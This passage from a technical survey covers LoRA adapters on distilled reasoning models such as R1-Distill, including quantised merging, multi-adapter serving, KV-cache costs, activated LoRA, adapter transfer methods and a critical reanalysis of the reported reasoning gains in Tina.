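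The problem is greater with quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits, often four, to save memory. A developer who trains an adapter on a quantised model fits it to the rounded weights, Q(W). There are then three ways to merge it:

- Add the update to the original weights W. The result differs from the trained combination by the original rounding error, W − Q(W), and may behave better or worse.
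- Convert Q(W) to 16 bits and add the update. This stays close to the trained combination but gives up the memory saving.
- Add the update to Q(W) and round the result to four bits again. This saves memory but can erase small changes.

Hugging Face warns that merging an adapter into quantised weights causes small deviations, and PEFT does not support merging for every quantisation setting. For an experiment, it is safest to test the adapter unmerged on the same quantised model used in training. Someone who plans to release a merged model should test the merged version.

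### Serving many adapters at once

A company may want one copy of R1-Distill to serve a medical adapter, a coding adapter and a refusal adapter. Merging is a poor fit because the server would have to change the model's weights each time it switched adapters. LMSYS (2023), which presented the serving system S-LoRA, compared merging with separate computation on a 24-gigabyte GPU and concluded that separate computation was the right choice for serving many adapters, because more adapters mean more frequent switches.

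Servers process requests in batches. Generating a token requires the GPU to read the model's weights from memory, and a batch spreads the cost of that reading over many requests. Requests for different adapters can share a batch because most of the work is the same:

output for request i = Wxᵢ + (αᵢ/rᵢ)BᵢAᵢxᵢ

The server computes Wx for all requests together, then adds the correction from each request's adapter. Punica, another system from 2023, introduced GPU routines that compute these corrections for many adapters in one operation. S-LoRA added memory management, keeping inactive adapters in main memory and letting active ones share GPU memory with the data stored for ongoing answers. LMSYS explains that reserving a fixed amount of GPU memory for adapters wastes whatever the active ones don't use.

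The widely used open-source servers vLLM and SGLang now use these techniques. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* credits both earlier systems for the server's support for mixed batches. In vLLM, a user chooses an adapter by putting its name in the request's model field. SGLang also accepts the model's name followed by a colon and the adapter's name.

These servers have several limits:

- The operator sets a maximum number of adapters per batch. In SGLang, requests for the plain starting model take up one of these places.
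- An operator can pin an adapter so that it always stays on the GPU. If pinned adapters filled every place, requests for other adapters would never run, so SGLang always leaves at least one place unpinned.
- vLLM needs a maximum rank at least as high as that of the largest adapter, and Mintlify, which hosts a guide to these settings, notes that higher values use more memory. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, room for a rank-256 adapter takes about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 84 megabytes at rank 16.
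- Mixed batches run somewhat slower than batches with a single adapter. An answer on vLLM's forum, under *Does vLLM support concurrent decoding with multiple LoRA adapters in online inference?*, calls the difference generally modest but gives no measurements.
- vLLM can load new adapters while running, but its documentation calls this risky in production because users may be able to change which adapters the server offers.

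PEFT can also run mixed batches, but only for inference and only with unmerged adapters. It does not support mixed batches for DoRA, the LoRA variant that Yin and colleagues tested. Hugging Face recommends specialised servers when there are many adapters.

### Switching in the middle of an answer

Switching adapters takes more computation when it happens partway through an answer. To generate each token, the model's attention layers use the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens. The program stores these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

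The cached keys and values depend on which adapter was active when the program computed them. An adapter on the key projection changes the keys directly. Even an adapter on only the MLPs changes the keys and values in every layer after the first one it modifies, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) points out that the program therefore has to pass the whole text through all the layers again to get the correct cache for a new adapter.

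In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, this cache takes 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A rank-16 adapter on all seven projections has 81,920 × 16 parameters per layer, where 81,920 is the sum of the projections' input and output sizes.

| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two bytes per number | Size |
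|---|---|
| Whole model | 16.1 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB |
| KV cache for a 10,000-token chain of thought | 1.3 GB |

The cache is about 16 times the size of the adapter. Processing 10,000 tokens again is therefore a larger part of a switch than loading the new adapter.

*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed this recomputation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one H200 GPU. It took 41 milliseconds for about 2,000 tokens, 156 milliseconds for about 8,000 and 919 milliseconds for about 32,700. The model took roughly as long to generate seven or eight new tokens as to recompute 8,000 existing ones. Recomputation is much faster than generation because the GPU can process all the existing tokens in parallel.

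For one user, a single switch during a long answer therefore adds little time, but frequent switches add more. When Huang and colleagues changed the adapter every 32 tokens in an 8,000-token conversation, a method that avoids recomputation took 16% less total time than full recomputation. With a change every 128 tokens, the saving was 4%. Long chains of thought make each recomputation slower, and a busy server may have many chains to recompute.

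Keeping the old cache after a swap would be faster, but the new adapter would then work from keys and values computed with the old one. Ordinary LoRA training does not prepare an adapter for this mixture, so the result is not a fair test of either adapter. vLLM prevents this by labelling each stored block with its adapter, so a request for a different adapter matches none of the blocks and vLLM computes new ones. In PEFT, users who pass a cache from one call to the next have to keep each adapter's cache separate themselves.

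Huang and colleagues' method converts the old cache exactly, but only for an adapter that sits in the model's last layer and whose A matrices for keys and values never change. The earlier layers are frozen, so every version of the adapter receives the same input u. The program stores Wu and Au for each token. When a new version arrives with a different B, the program adds the scaled product of B and Au to Wu to get the new key or value, then applies the usual adjustment for position to the keys. Finally, it recomputes the last layer for the latest token only.

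With about 32,700 tokens, this was 51 times faster than full recomputation. Huang and colleagues used random adapter updates and did not test whether an adapter restricted in this way can learn useful skills. Thinking Machines Lab advises adapting every layer, which is a reason to doubt that it can.

### Activated LoRA

Activated LoRA (aLoRA) lets an adapter start partway through a text and use the starting model's cache for everything before that point. A short sequence of tokens, called the invocation sequence, marks the start. The program uses the original weights for earlier tokens and the adapted weights from the invocation sequence onwards:

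- earlier tokens: key = W x
- invocation sequence and later tokens: key = (W + ΔW) x, where ΔW is the scaled product BA

The same rule applies to queries and values. Because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, nothing after the invocation sequence can affect the earlier tokens, so their cache is identical with and without the adapter.

An aLoRA adapter still reads the starting model's keys and values, but it is trained to do so, unlike an ordinary adapter swapped in with the old cache. Greenewald and colleagues found that aLoRA sometimes needs a higher rank. They suggest this is because an ordinary adapter can change the stored keys and values to carry information it will need later, whereas an aLoRA adapter has to use the existing ones.

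Suppose R1-Distill writes a 10,000-token chain of thought and an adapter then checks it, using a 20-token instruction. An ordinary adapter must process all 10,020 tokens before responding, while an aLoRA adapter processes only the 20 in the instruction. If five ordinary adapters check the same text at once, each needs its own 1.3-gigabyte cache, but five aLoRA adapters can share one.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) added aLoRA to vLLM and compared it with ordinary LoRA. In their tests on Granite 3.2 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, the starting model answered a prompt and an adapter then wrote a 16-token evaluation. With 1,024-token prompts, 84% of cache lookups succeeded for the aLoRA adapter and none did for ordinary LoRA. With 65,000-token prompts, the evaluation step was up to 58 times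 faster with aLoRA. Part of the gain came from shorter queues. Waiting times for ordinary LoRA rose sharply at prompts as short as 512 tokens because the server was busy recomputing caches.

The 58-fold gain applies only to the short evaluation. A distilled reasoning model would spend most of its time writing the chain of thought, so the gain for the whole process would be much smaller. Li and colleagues also used random text and random adapters, which is reasonable for measuring speed but doesn't measure quality.

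Greenewald and colleagues compared the quality of aLoRA and ordinary LoRA by training both on seven tasks for each of four Llama and Mistral models. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. On Llama 3.1 8B, aLoRA scored 85% to LoRA's 70% on classifying Bengali hate speech, but 35% to LoRA's 86% on a task that involved altering Hindi sentences.

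An aLoRA adapter trained for Granite 3.2 8B to detect jailbreak attempts caught 86.3% of them, and an ordinary LoRA adapter caught 89.8%. They incorrectly flagged 1.3% and 1.1% of harmless prompts, respectively. None of the models tested was a distilled reasoning model.

Given these results, aLoRA suits short checks on text the starting model has already processed. It is less suitable when an adapter should change how the model processes a request from the beginning. Users also can't merge an aLoRA adapter into the model, because the same weights have to behave differently before and after the invocation sequence. When the starting model resumes, it can reuse the earlier cache but has to recompute any text the adapter wrote.

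### Loading errors that look like changes in behaviour

Some loading errors leave the model writing fluent text, so the resulting scores can pass for an effect of the adapter. Four are particularly relevant to distilled reasoning models:

- **Wrong starting model.** An adapter trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B loads on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses many harmful requests. A researcher could credit the adapter with that refusal. To check, compare the name and revision of the loaded model with the training record, then test the model with the adapter switched off. Its reasoning and refusal scores should match the known scores of the intended starting model.
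- **Wrong chat template.** A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use different markers, despite their similar weights. A wrong template can change both accuracy and refusal. To check, print the complete formatted prompt and compare its tokens with a training example. The comparison run without the adapter should use exactly the same tokens.
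- **Missing thinking tags.** R1-Distill models place their chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag. If the prompt format leaves out the opening tag, the model may answer without reasoning, and the lower accuracy can look like damage from the adapter. To check, count the responses that have a non-empty chain of thought and a closing tag, both with and without the adapter. If the counts are low in both cases, the prompt format or the length limit is probably at fault. If only the adapter lowers the count, it may have learned to skip reasoning from training examples without any, which is a real effect.
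- **Adapter not applied.** The model then behaves exactly like the starting model, and a researcher may conclude that the training had no effect. Hugging Face describes one common cause: calling `get_peft_model`, which creates a new adapter, instead of `PeftModel.from_pretrained`, which loads a saved one. To check, run one prompt with the adapter on and off and compare the probabilities for the next token. They should differ. Sampled answers are not a reliable test, because they vary even when the model stays the same.

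PEFT's `get_model_status` function can help find out why an adapter has no effect. It reports how many adapter layers exist and whether they are switched on, with the value "irregular" if only some are. An adapter on all seven projections of R1-Distill-Llama-8B should have 7 × 32 = 224 layers. The right count does not prove that the saved weights loaded, since a new adapter has the same number of layers. If every B matrix is zero, the saved weights did not load.

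An adapter on a server may seem to have no effect because of how the request is written. If a test script sends the starting model's name to vLLM, it tests the starting model, even when the adapter is loaded. NVIDIA specifies that requests to Dynamo, its serving software, must match the adapter's name exactly, including capital letters. Some Dynamo installations that run vLLM use separate workers to read prompts and to generate answers, so the operator has to load the adapter on both.

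## Using an adapter on a model it was not trained on

PEFT does not check a model's weights, so people can try an adapter trained on an ordinary model on the distilled reasoning version of that model, without new training or access to the original data. How well this works depends partly on how distillation changed the model.

### Adding BA to changed weights

Suppose a developer trains an adapter on a model with a weight matrix W, and distillation changes that matrix to W + D. With the adapter attached, the distilled model uses

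W + D + sBA

where s is the scaling factor, α/r. For an input x, this matrix produces Wx + Dx + sBAx. The adapter's term, sBAx, does not contain D, so for the same input the adapter adds exactly the same vector as it did in the original model.

In a real network, the input usually changes too. The vector x is an activation, a result computed by earlier parts of the network, and distillation changed those parts as well. If the new input is x + δ, the adapter's term becomes

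sBA(x + δ) = sBAx + sBAδ

The error, sBAδ, depends on the direction of δ as well as its size. Each row of A measures the input along one direction, so a rank-16 adapter responds to at most 16 independent directions in the 1,536-dimensional activations of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. If δ is at right angles to all the rows, Aδ is zero and the adapter's output does not change.

For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = (1, 0), which picks out the first of the two numbers in its input. If distillation changes the input from (2, 1) to (2, 5), A still gives 2. If distillation instead changes the input to (−2, 1), an equally large change, A gives −2 and the adapter pushes the output in the opposite direction.

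Even if the adapter's output, sBAx, is correct, it may not have the effect it had on the original model, because later layers turn it into a change in the model's answer, and the weight change D alters those layers too. Distillation may also have taught the model the same skill as the adapter, in which case the adapter adds little, or taught it a conflicting habit. A distilled reasoning model also writes long chains of thought, so an adapter trained on short answers receives activations from a kind of text that was not in its training data.

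Copying an adapter should therefore work best when D is small and barely changes the role of the adapter's directions. You can check part of this with little compute by running the same text through both models and comparing Ax at every adapted matrix. A large difference suggests the adapter may work poorly, but a small one doesn't guarantee success, because later layers may still respond differently.

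The size of the change also depends on which model the adapter was trained on. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, not from the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If Meta's chat training added C to the base weights W, and DeepSeek's distillation added D, then moving an adapter from the chat model to the distilled model changes the weights beneath it from W + C to W + D, a difference of D − C.

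### Resa: reasoning adapters moved to R1-Distill

*Resa* (Wang, Asilis et al., 2025) tested this kind of transfer on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using adapters made with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Resa*, the dictionary had 65,536 features, and the SAE used 32 for each token.

The method has two stages:

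1. **Train the SAE.** The researchers run questions and verified answers through a source model. Each answer appears between thinking tags, but there is no worked reasoning. They record the activations at one of the model's 28 layers, by default the 12th, and train the SAE to reproduce them. The loss is the squared distance between each activation x and its reconstruction x̃.
2. **Train the adapters.** They freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of a target model, so that later layers receive x̃ instead of x. They then train rank-32 adapters to bring the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE closer to its probabilities without it. The loss is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

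After training, the SAE is removed and the adapters are kept. Both stages together cost about $1 and take about 20 minutes. The target is usually R1-Distill, and the source is either R1-Distill or one of the Tina models, which are R1-Distill models trained further with RL.

Wang and colleagues also trained some adapters on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, then attached them to R1-Distill without further training to test whether they were portable. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, D is exactly the change made by distillation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, D also includes Qwen's additional mathematics training.

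The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report the best of several saved checkpoints for each adapter, and the last column averages all the checkpoints they list.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with | Best checkpoint | Average of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 41.2 | One score only |
| Ordinary SFT on the same data | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| Adapter trained on R1-Distill | 47.3 | 46.2 |
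| Adapter moved from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.9 | 46.0 |
| Adapter moved from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 | 44.9 |

On the best checkpoints, both moved adapters score slightly higher than the adapter trained directly on R1-Distill, but choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark scores favours lucky results. On the averages, the directly trained adapter comes first and the one from Qwen2.5-1.5B last, as expected if a larger D does more harm. These gaps are small, though. One more correct AIME answer raises the six-benchmark average by about 0.6 points.

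The gain over unadapted R1-Distill is larger, at 4.8 points for the Qwen2.5-Math adapter and 3.7 for the Qwen2.5 adapter on the checkpoint averages. Some of this gain may come from a low baseline, because Wang and colleagues measured 23.3 on AIME 2024 for the unadapted model, whereas DeepSeek reported 28.9. Using DeepSeek's figure would raise the baseline average by about 0.9 points and leave most of the gain.

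Wang and colleagues conclude that their method isolates an abstract reasoning ability that can be combined with another model's knowledge, but their other results suggest a less specific effect. An SAE trained from scratch on unadapted R1-Distill gave a score of 48.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained on a Tina model, so the gain did not depend on a source with stronger reasoning. They also tried 26 layers and counted the "reasoning features" in each, defined as features active only at the thinking tags. The layer with the highest score, 49.4, had no such features.

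It is also unclear why this loss would improve scores. It compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, never with the correct answers, so it mainly trains the adapters to compensate for errors that the SAE introduces. The adapters might improve scores through a general change, such as longer or better-formatted answers, which could work on any closely related model. Comparing the length and format of answers with and without the adapters would help to test this.

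Wang and colleagues did not transfer an adapter trained without an SAE, so it isn't clear whether the SAE makes adapters portable or whether ordinary ones would transfer equally well. They also did not report how the Qwen adapters performed on the Qwen models, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of their effect survived the transfer. The evidence covers only one distilled model, at the smallest size.

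### LoRA-X: adapters designed for conversion

Resa's adapters moved unchanged. Other methods use the weights of both models to convert an adapter before attaching it. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, introduced a type of adapter designed for this purpose. Like TinyLoRA, it is based on the SVD of the frozen weights:

1. Apply SVD to each source matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, and keep the 320 largest singular values with their input and output directions.
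2. Train only changes to these singular values. Each matrix then has 320 trained numbers.
3. Measure how closely the singular directions of the source and target matrices match. Use the adapter only where the match is good, and pair a target matrix with one from a different source layer if that matches better.
4. Project the trained update, ΔW, onto the singular directions of the target matrix, Uₜ and Vₜ:

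ΔW′ = UₜUₜᵀ ΔW VₜVₜᵀ

The projection removes any part of the update that lies outside the directions the target matrix uses. A square matrix with no zero singular values uses every direction, so if Uₜ and Vₜ contain all its directions, step 4 returns ΔW unchanged. The query and output projection matrices of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are square, so the conversion would probably just copy their updates.

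Farhadzadeh and colleagues worked mainly with models that generate images from text. In one test they moved adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. Each adapter had learned a visual style from a few dozen images. The transferred "BlueFire" adapter scored 0.300 on a measure of image quality and match to the prompt, compared with 0.316 for one trained on SSD-1B. For a painting style, the scores were 0.320 and 0.319. The transferred adapters produced less varied images in both styles.

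Similar quality scores do not show that the style transferred. In later work by the same researchers, SSD-1B scored higher on this measure with no adapter (0.271) than with an adapter trained on origami images (0.244). The later work also includes a measure of style, which is more informative.

LoRA-X also can't simply convert an adapter already trained in the ordinary way. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues used the same projection to move an ordinary rank-32 adapter from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to a smaller distilled version, the quality score fell from 0.315 to 0.247. A LoRA-X adapter kept its score when moved between the same two models.

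Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested transfer in language models using two checkpoints of TinyLlama. The transferred adapter scored 0.88 for overlap with the reference text, and an adapter trained on the target checkpoint scored 0.86. They report no score for the target without an adapter. Two checkpoints of one model are also probably much more alike than a model and its distilled reasoning version. They leave transfer between different language-model architectures to future work.

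### Copying and converting ordinary image adapters

The follow-up, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), introduced ProLoRA, which converts ordinary adapters. ProLoRA splits the adapter's update, BA, into the part within the source matrix's singular directions and the part outside them, then projects each onto the corresponding part of the target matrix.

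The researchers also copied adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B without this conversion, matching similar layers but leaving BA unchanged. This is the image-model equivalent of adding BA to W + D. They tested adapters that teach the model a particular object, such as one person's dog, and an adapter for origami style.

| SSD-1B with | Object: image similarity (higher is better) | Origami: distance from trained adapter's style (lower is better) |
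|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.352 | 0.239 |
| Adapter copied from SDXL | 0.475 | 0.166 |
| Adapter converted by ProLoRA | 0.501 | 0.025 |
| Adapter trained on SSD-1B | 0.539 | Reference |

Copying the adapter kept about two thirds of the gain for objects but removed less than a third of the distance for origami style. ProLoRA kept about 80% of the object gain and removed about 90% of the style distance. Results for the same pair of models can therefore vary widely between adapters, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that another will work.

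It is unclear whether R1-Distill would be an easier or a harder target than SSD-1B. Copying should be easier because R1-Distill keeps every layer of its starting model, whereas SSD-1B has fewer blocks than SDXL. But R1-Distill's activations may have changed more, because it was trained to imitate R1, a different model that answers differently, while SSD-1B was trained to imitate SDXL, the model that the adapters came from.

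### Cross-LoRA: conversion between language-model families

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, aimed to convert ordinary adapters between language models of different families and sizes. Their method uses no training data and took about six minutes on a V100 GPU. For each adapted matrix, it has three steps:

1. Find the 320 largest singular values of the source and target matrices, with their directions.
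2. Use least squares to find linear maps that bring the source directions as close as possible to the target directions.
3. Project BA onto the aligned directions, and attach the result to the target model.

A linear map can turn the 320 source directions into the 320 target directions with no error, so the least-squares problem in step 2 has an exact solution and the aligned directions are the target's own. For two models of the same size, the method keeps only the part of BA that lies within the target's 320 main directions.

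The projection could remove most of the adapter. A query matrix in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has 1,536 input and 1,536 output directions. If BA's directions were unrelated to the 320 main ones, the projection would keep about 320/1,536, or 21%, of BA's squared size on each side, and about 4% overall. Xia and colleagues justify keeping only 320 components by estimating that they hold more than 99% of the squared size of the model's weights, but that estimate doesn't measure how much of the adapter they hold.

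When the two models have different sizes, the formula printed for step 3 multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not match, so the paper does not fully specify the conversion for the case it was designed to handle.

Xia and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where a transferred adapter raised Gemma-2-2B from 71.4% to 75.2%. Gemma reached 73.6% with an adapter trained directly on it. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.4% to 70.7% with a transferred adapter and to 70.8% with one trained directly on it.

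Elsewhere the transferred adapters had little effect. Twelve of the 16 scores changed by 0.3% or less relative to the model without an adapter. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, direct training raised Llama-3.2-3B from 56.6% to 60.9%, but the transferred adapter reached only 56.7%. Xia and colleagues report average relative gains of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for directly trained ones. But the figures in their results table average 0.67% and 1.32%, so transfer gave about half the gain of direct training.

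The projection may have removed most of each adapter, which would explain these small changes. Comparing the size of BA before and after conversion would test this. Without that check, a user could mistake an almost empty adapter for one that transferred safely, because both would leave the model's other abilities intact.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the projection loses some task-specific information and that transfer is less reliable between models with different attention designs or activation functions. They did not test a distilled reasoning model. R1-Distill has the same architecture as its starting model, so moving an adapter between the two doesn't require a method for mismatched shapes, and copying the adapter unchanged is the obvious baseline for any conversion method.

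### Transfer with further training

Someone who has data for the task can use the old adapter as a starting point. *GRAFT* (2026) takes an ordinary adapter trained on one model and fine-tunes it on another. Similarly, a user could load an adapter from the original model onto R1-Distill and continue training it there.

The ProLoRA experiments suggest that starting from a converted adapter can save training time, at least for images. After 250 training steps on SSD-1B, object adapters initialized from a converted SDXL adapter scored 0.524 for image similarity, while those initialized with random values scored 0.368. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 0.558 with the converted adapter and 0.539 with random values.

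If the original training data is missing, the source model can help replace it. *GRAFT* describes an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, in which the source model and its adapter act as a teacher for a new adapter on the target model. Trans-LoRA generates synthetic examples from a few real ones and filters them with a second model. If the source is an ordinary chat model, its examples may lack a chain of thought, which could teach a distilled model to skip its reasoning.

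### Safety and chat adapters

The language-model experiments in Resa, LoRA-X and Cross-LoRA measured performance on mathematics and science, prompt generation, and multiple-choice questions. None measured refusal or tested whether a chat adapter keeps its effect when moved from an ordinary model to the distilled reasoning version. Resa's gains in mathematics are weak evidence about how a refusal adapter would transfer, because that adapter may depend on entirely different directions in the activations.

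The choice of source model also affects how much of the refusal behaviour the adapter contains. A chat model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refuses many harmful requests, so refusal training gives it little to learn and may produce only a small update. Most of its refusal behaviour is in its own weights, which are not transferred with the adapter. An adapter trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, would have to contain more of that behaviour, and would also avoid the extra change C from chat training.

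A useful experiment would train a refusal adapter on Llama-3.1-8B and attach it to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same prompt format for both. It would compare four versions of the distilled model: one with no adapter, one with the moved adapter, one with an adapter trained on the distilled model itself using the same refusal data, and one with a random adapter of the same size. The random adapter is included because any large disturbance can stop a model from giving usable answers to harmful requests, and a judge might then label its broken output safe. Each version would need tests on harmful requests, harmless requests and mathematics. Testing the moved adapter on Llama-3.1-8B as well would help distinguish a failed transfer from an adapter that never worked.

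## Effects on reasoning performance

An R1-Distill model already writes long chains of thought, so an adapter has to improve on reasoning that the model learned through distillation. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from adapters that cost as little as $9 to train and test. The gains are much smaller when the same models answer the same questions several times. The evidence is stronger for adapters that teach an ordinary chat model to reason.

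### Tina: reinforcement learning on two GPUs

The Tina models are R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with adapters trained by GRPO. Most runs used rank 32, α = 128 and a learning rate of 0.000001. The model wrote four answers of up to 3,584 tokens each to every problem. Most runs combined a reward for correct answers with a smaller reward for answers in the expected layout.

Wang and colleagues took their main training data and rewards from five existing models: STILL-3, DeepScaleR and Open-RS1, 2 and 3. Other teams had made these models by training all the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL, so each serves as a full-parameter counterpart to a Tina model. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AMC23 (40 competition problems) and Minerva (272 problems at roughly undergraduate level).

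| Source of data and rewards | Adapter (Tina) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 48.16 | 44.86 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.38 | 48.74 |
| Open-RS1 | 48.56 | 44.47 |
| Open-RS2 | 50.60 | 41.60 |
| Open-RS3 | 49.45 | 46.06 |

The unadapted model averaged 41.18, so the best adapter appears to add 9.4 points. On AIME 2024, that adapter scored 43.33% and the unadapted model 23.33%.

Training used two L40S GPUs, which rent for about $1 an hour each. Reaching the best checkpoint cost $8, and testing it cost $1. A full training run cost $14, and all the experiments together cost $798.

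*Tina* also claims a 260-fold reduction in cost. That figure matches a comparison between the $14 run and DeepScaleR, which cost $3,629. But the best Tina model used the data from Open-RS2, which cost $42 to train, so the saving relative to Open-RS2 was threefold.

### How much of the gain is noise

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 43.33% means 13 correct answers and 23.33% means 7. The standard error of a score of 13 out of 30 is

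√(0.433 × 0.567 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. This covers two kinds of luck: which problems the exam happened to contain, and which answers the model happened to sample.

A model's score can vary widely even when it answers the same 30 problems again. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The model averaged 28.7, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the same model's scores ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 across 16 seeds.

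The main results in *Tina* come from one run per benchmark, and the unadapted model happened to score low. An appendix gives averages over ten runs for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The unadapted model's score rises from 23.3 to 29.0 on AIME 2024 (close to the 28.9 that DeepSeek reported), from 16.7 to 21.7 on AIME 2025, and from 62.5 to 71.5 on AMC23. With these three averages in place of the single-run scores, its average across the six benchmarks rises from 41.2 to 44.5.

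The choice of checkpoints raised the adapters' reported scores. In the Open-RS2 run, Wang and colleagues saved the adapter every 50 steps, tested all 17 checkpoints on the six benchmarks, and reported the one with the highest average, which was 50.60 at step 450. The checkpoints on either side averaged 43.58 and 43.05. Between steps 450 and 500, the AIME 2024 score fell from 43.33 to 20.00.

Other runs show the same pattern. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average of all 17 in five runs, including three variations on the Open-RS3 run.

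| Run | Best checkpoint | Average of 17 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 50.60 | 46.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 49.45 | 45.8 |
| Open-RS3 with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 49.53 | 46.0 |
| Open-RS3 with a 10,000-token limit | 50.63 | 46.0 |
| Open-RS3 with format rewards only | 50.56 | 46.2 |

The averages are almost identical, even though the runs used different rewards, algorithms and length limits. The apparent gain of 9.4 points for Open-RS2 then breaks down into three parts:

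- 3.3 points come from the unadapted model's unlucky run (41.2 instead of 44.5).
- 4.6 points come from reporting the best checkpoint instead of the average one (50.6 instead of 46.0).
- 1.5 points remain as the gain of an average checkpoint over the unadapted model.

Most of the variation between checkpoints looks random. The standard deviation was 1.9 points in the Open-RS2 run and 1.5 in the Open-RS3 run, and sampling noise alone would give about 1.4, judging by how much the unadapted model's scores vary between seeds. Step 450 may still have been somewhat better than the other checkpoints, in which case part of the 4.6 points is a true gain. The last five checkpoints averaged only 45.1, so the early ones, which had little training, do not explain the low average.

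The Resa adapters in the previous section had the same low baseline, so this correction would reduce their gain from almost five points to less than two.

### Ten runs of one adapter

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests for one of their adapters, trained on DeepScaleR's data. The table shows ten-run averages for its best checkpoint, at step 1,000.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
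| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.0 | 21.7 | 71.5 |
| With the Tina adapter | 37.0 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepScaleR (full fine-tuning) | 37.0 | 25.7 | 68.3 |

In single runs, the adapter appeared to add 20 points on AIME 2024, 10 on AIME 2025 and 5 on AMC23. Over ten runs, the gains were 8, 3 and 0. The average gain across six benchmarks fell from 7.2 points to 3.2, and about one point of the remaining gain comes from a single run on GPQA. Wang and colleagues say that repeated testing changes scores by around 2% on average and leaves their conclusions intact. But repeated testing raised the baseline's scores and lowered the adapter's AIME scores, so the average gain shrank by more than half.

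The 8-point gain on AIME 2024 is probably real for those 30 problems. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 3-point gain on AIME 2025 could easily be due to chance.

Longer training harmed this adapter. By step 2,500, its average on seven benchmarks, including the additional OlympiadBench, was 36.5, compared with 45.8 for the unadapted model, a drop too large to be noise. Anyone training a similar adapter therefore needs to test checkpoints during training, preferably on problems left out of the final evaluation. Using the same problems to choose a checkpoint and to report its score would produce the same selection effect as in the main results of *Tina*.

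### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Matching a fully trained model is impressive only if full training improved that model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested all five of Tina's fully trained counterparts, but not Tina itself, under standard conditions, with ten seeds for AIME and AMC23 and three for other benchmarks.

The three Open-RS models scored between 28.9 and 31.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for R1-Distill. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in any of them, or in STILL-3. Tina's nine-point lead over Open-RS2 is therefore over a model that had barely improved on R1-Distill. Open-RS2's single run was also unlucky, since its six-benchmark average rises from 41.6 to 44.8 over ten runs in Tina's appendix.

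DeepScaleR is a better comparison, because it was the only RL-trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with clear gains across benchmarks. The Tina adapter matched it on AIME 2024 over ten runs, at a small fraction of the training cost. The comparison is less clear on the newer AIME 2025 problems. The adapter scored 24.7, while DeepScaleR scored 25.7 in Tina's tests and 30.3 in those of Hochlehnert and colleagues.

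Such differences between laboratories are common. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. A low limit on answer length or a missing chat template also reduced accuracy. The team recommends at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. An adapter and its starting model should also run on the same hardware and software, with the same token limit.

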